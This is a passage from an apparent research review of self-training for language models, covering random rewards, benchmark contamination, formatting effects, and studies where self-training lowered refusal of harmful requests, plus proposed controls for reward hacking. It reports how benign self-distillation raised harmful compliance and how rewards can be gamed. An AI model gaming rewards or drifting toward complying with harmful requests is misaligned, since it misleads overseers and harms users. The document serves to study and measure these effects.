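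The Qwen model often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share to more than 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

Random rewards are as likely to push an answer's probability down as up, so on average they should do nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave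 a consistent gain.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. On new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. But the arithmetic test isn't decisive, because writing code without running it may help less with long calculations than with competition problems.

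Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can raise a model's scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random updates regardless of model family, and describes the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to find out what a model can already do.

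All these explanations give reason to doubt gains measured only with Qwen models on old mathematics benchmarks. In the MATH-500 experiment, majority-vote rewards produced a 27-point gain, less than 6 points more than random rewards did, so most of the gain didn't require the vote. The same may be true of some of R-Zero's gains. G-Zero's largest gain with Qwen was on AIME 2025, held in February 2025. Xu and colleagues give March 2025 as the end of Qwen3's training data, so Qwen3 may have seen the problems in training.

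### Learning to finish an answer

A base model has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, so it may solve a problem and then invent another one, repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, or give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Suppose it solves half the problems, but the program can read only 70% of its answers. If readability doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, the model scores 35%. Training that makes 95% of the answers readable raises the score to 47.5% without making the model any better at mathematics.

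Other studies have found effects this large. Shao, Li and colleagues raised a model's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points by rewarding any answer inside a box, right or wrong. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4% from adding an irrelevant prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format, which base models haven't been trained on, greatly lowered Qwen's starting score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model could get without that format.

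Scores also depend on the scoring rules. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) notes that when a multiple-choice answer isn't in the expected form, one widely used scoring program searches the text for a letter. A stricter program would mark the same answer wrong.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few solved examples. That comparison would be useful for R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero, whose main experiments start from base models. Formatting probably also affects open-ended scores, since a judge will mark down a good resignation letter if three paragraphs of unrelated text follow it.

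### What else self-training changes

Self-training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training tasks are harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared four published Absolute Zero models with the models they started from. (This Shao is not the first author of *Spurious Rewards*.) The first three columns of results show the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge rated safe. The last column shows how often the coding models refused to write malicious software.

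| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. The most alarming-looking drop was in refusals, but the test counts irrelevant or useless code as a failure to refuse, so a model that has learned to answer everything with code would do badly even if it couldn't write working malware. The comparison also doesn't show whether self-play is worse than ordinary training on coding problems, and the starting models were not very safe.

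In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or a majority-vote method. Refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to around 70–75%. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate on 520 requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% with the majority-vote method.

Liu and colleagues largely prevented this by penalizing changes during training to the internal features most responsible for refusal, which made up less than 2% of the total. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the gains in ability were about the same. However, their recommended setting also made the model refuse up to 18% of harmless requests.

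*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied a method closer to G-Zero. The researchers added a short cue to a request and trained the model to answer without the cue as it would with it. The updated model then supplied the answers for the next step. The training set was 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely, and the cue was an innocuous phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

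With the cue "Excellent", Qwen3-14B's compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 64% for Qwen. These figures come from the training stage with the highest combined score on two harmfulness tests, so selection may have inflated them somewhat, though not by 60 points.

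Harmless training requests chosen at random did not have this effect. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected harmless requests whose updates pushed the model toward unsafe answers, compliance reached 83% for Qwen and 70% for Phi-4. The same models reached only 24% and 21% on a second test, which scores how harmful the answers are.

G-Zero may avoid this problem because it trains mostly on ordinary requests and uses DPO instead of matching token probabilities. But its proposer doesn't choose requests at random, and none of its seven reported scores measures safety.

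Safety tests need controls as much as ability tests do. In *Phantom Gains*, a test with 10 harmful requests suggested that self-training had lowered refusals by 10 points, but a test with 50 didn't confirm it. Three repetitions gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points. Liu and colleagues found drops more than twice that size, on ten times as many requests.

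### What a convincing study would include

A hidden check should measure something that the training never rewards. For resignation letters, researchers could put a notice period and a last working day in each request, then have a program check whether the letter states them correctly. They shouldn't use the result to train the model or to choose which training round to keep. This check wouldn't measure tact, but if a judge's score rose while the letters got these facts wrong more often, that would be clear evidence of reward hacking.

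A random-reward control would show how much the reward contributes. In one G-Zero run, the proposer could receive random rewards. In another, a coin toss could decide whether the hinted or the unhinted answer is labelled better. If the model improved as much in the coin-toss run as in the original, the rule that hinted answers are better would have added nothing. J-Zero could likewise train its judge on randomly ordered pairs. At least one starting model should come from outside the Qwen family and already be instruction-tuned, so that learning to finish an answer can't explain most of the gain.

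Researchers should repeat the whole loop, including the proposer's training, with at least three random seeds, and evaluate the frozen starting model several times. They should also fix the number of rounds in advance and publish the results of every round. Ten rounds would be more informative than two or three, which are too few because SCOPE without its quality gates seemed to work until the third. They could also run a safety test alongside the other benchmarks, with several hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones to detect excessive refusal.

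Finally, people should compare letters from the first and last models without knowing which is which, as in the SpyRL study. Having three people rate each pair would show how much they agree, and looking separately at pairs of similar length would show whether raters simply prefer longer letters. At five minutes per rating, 400 pairs would take 100 hours.
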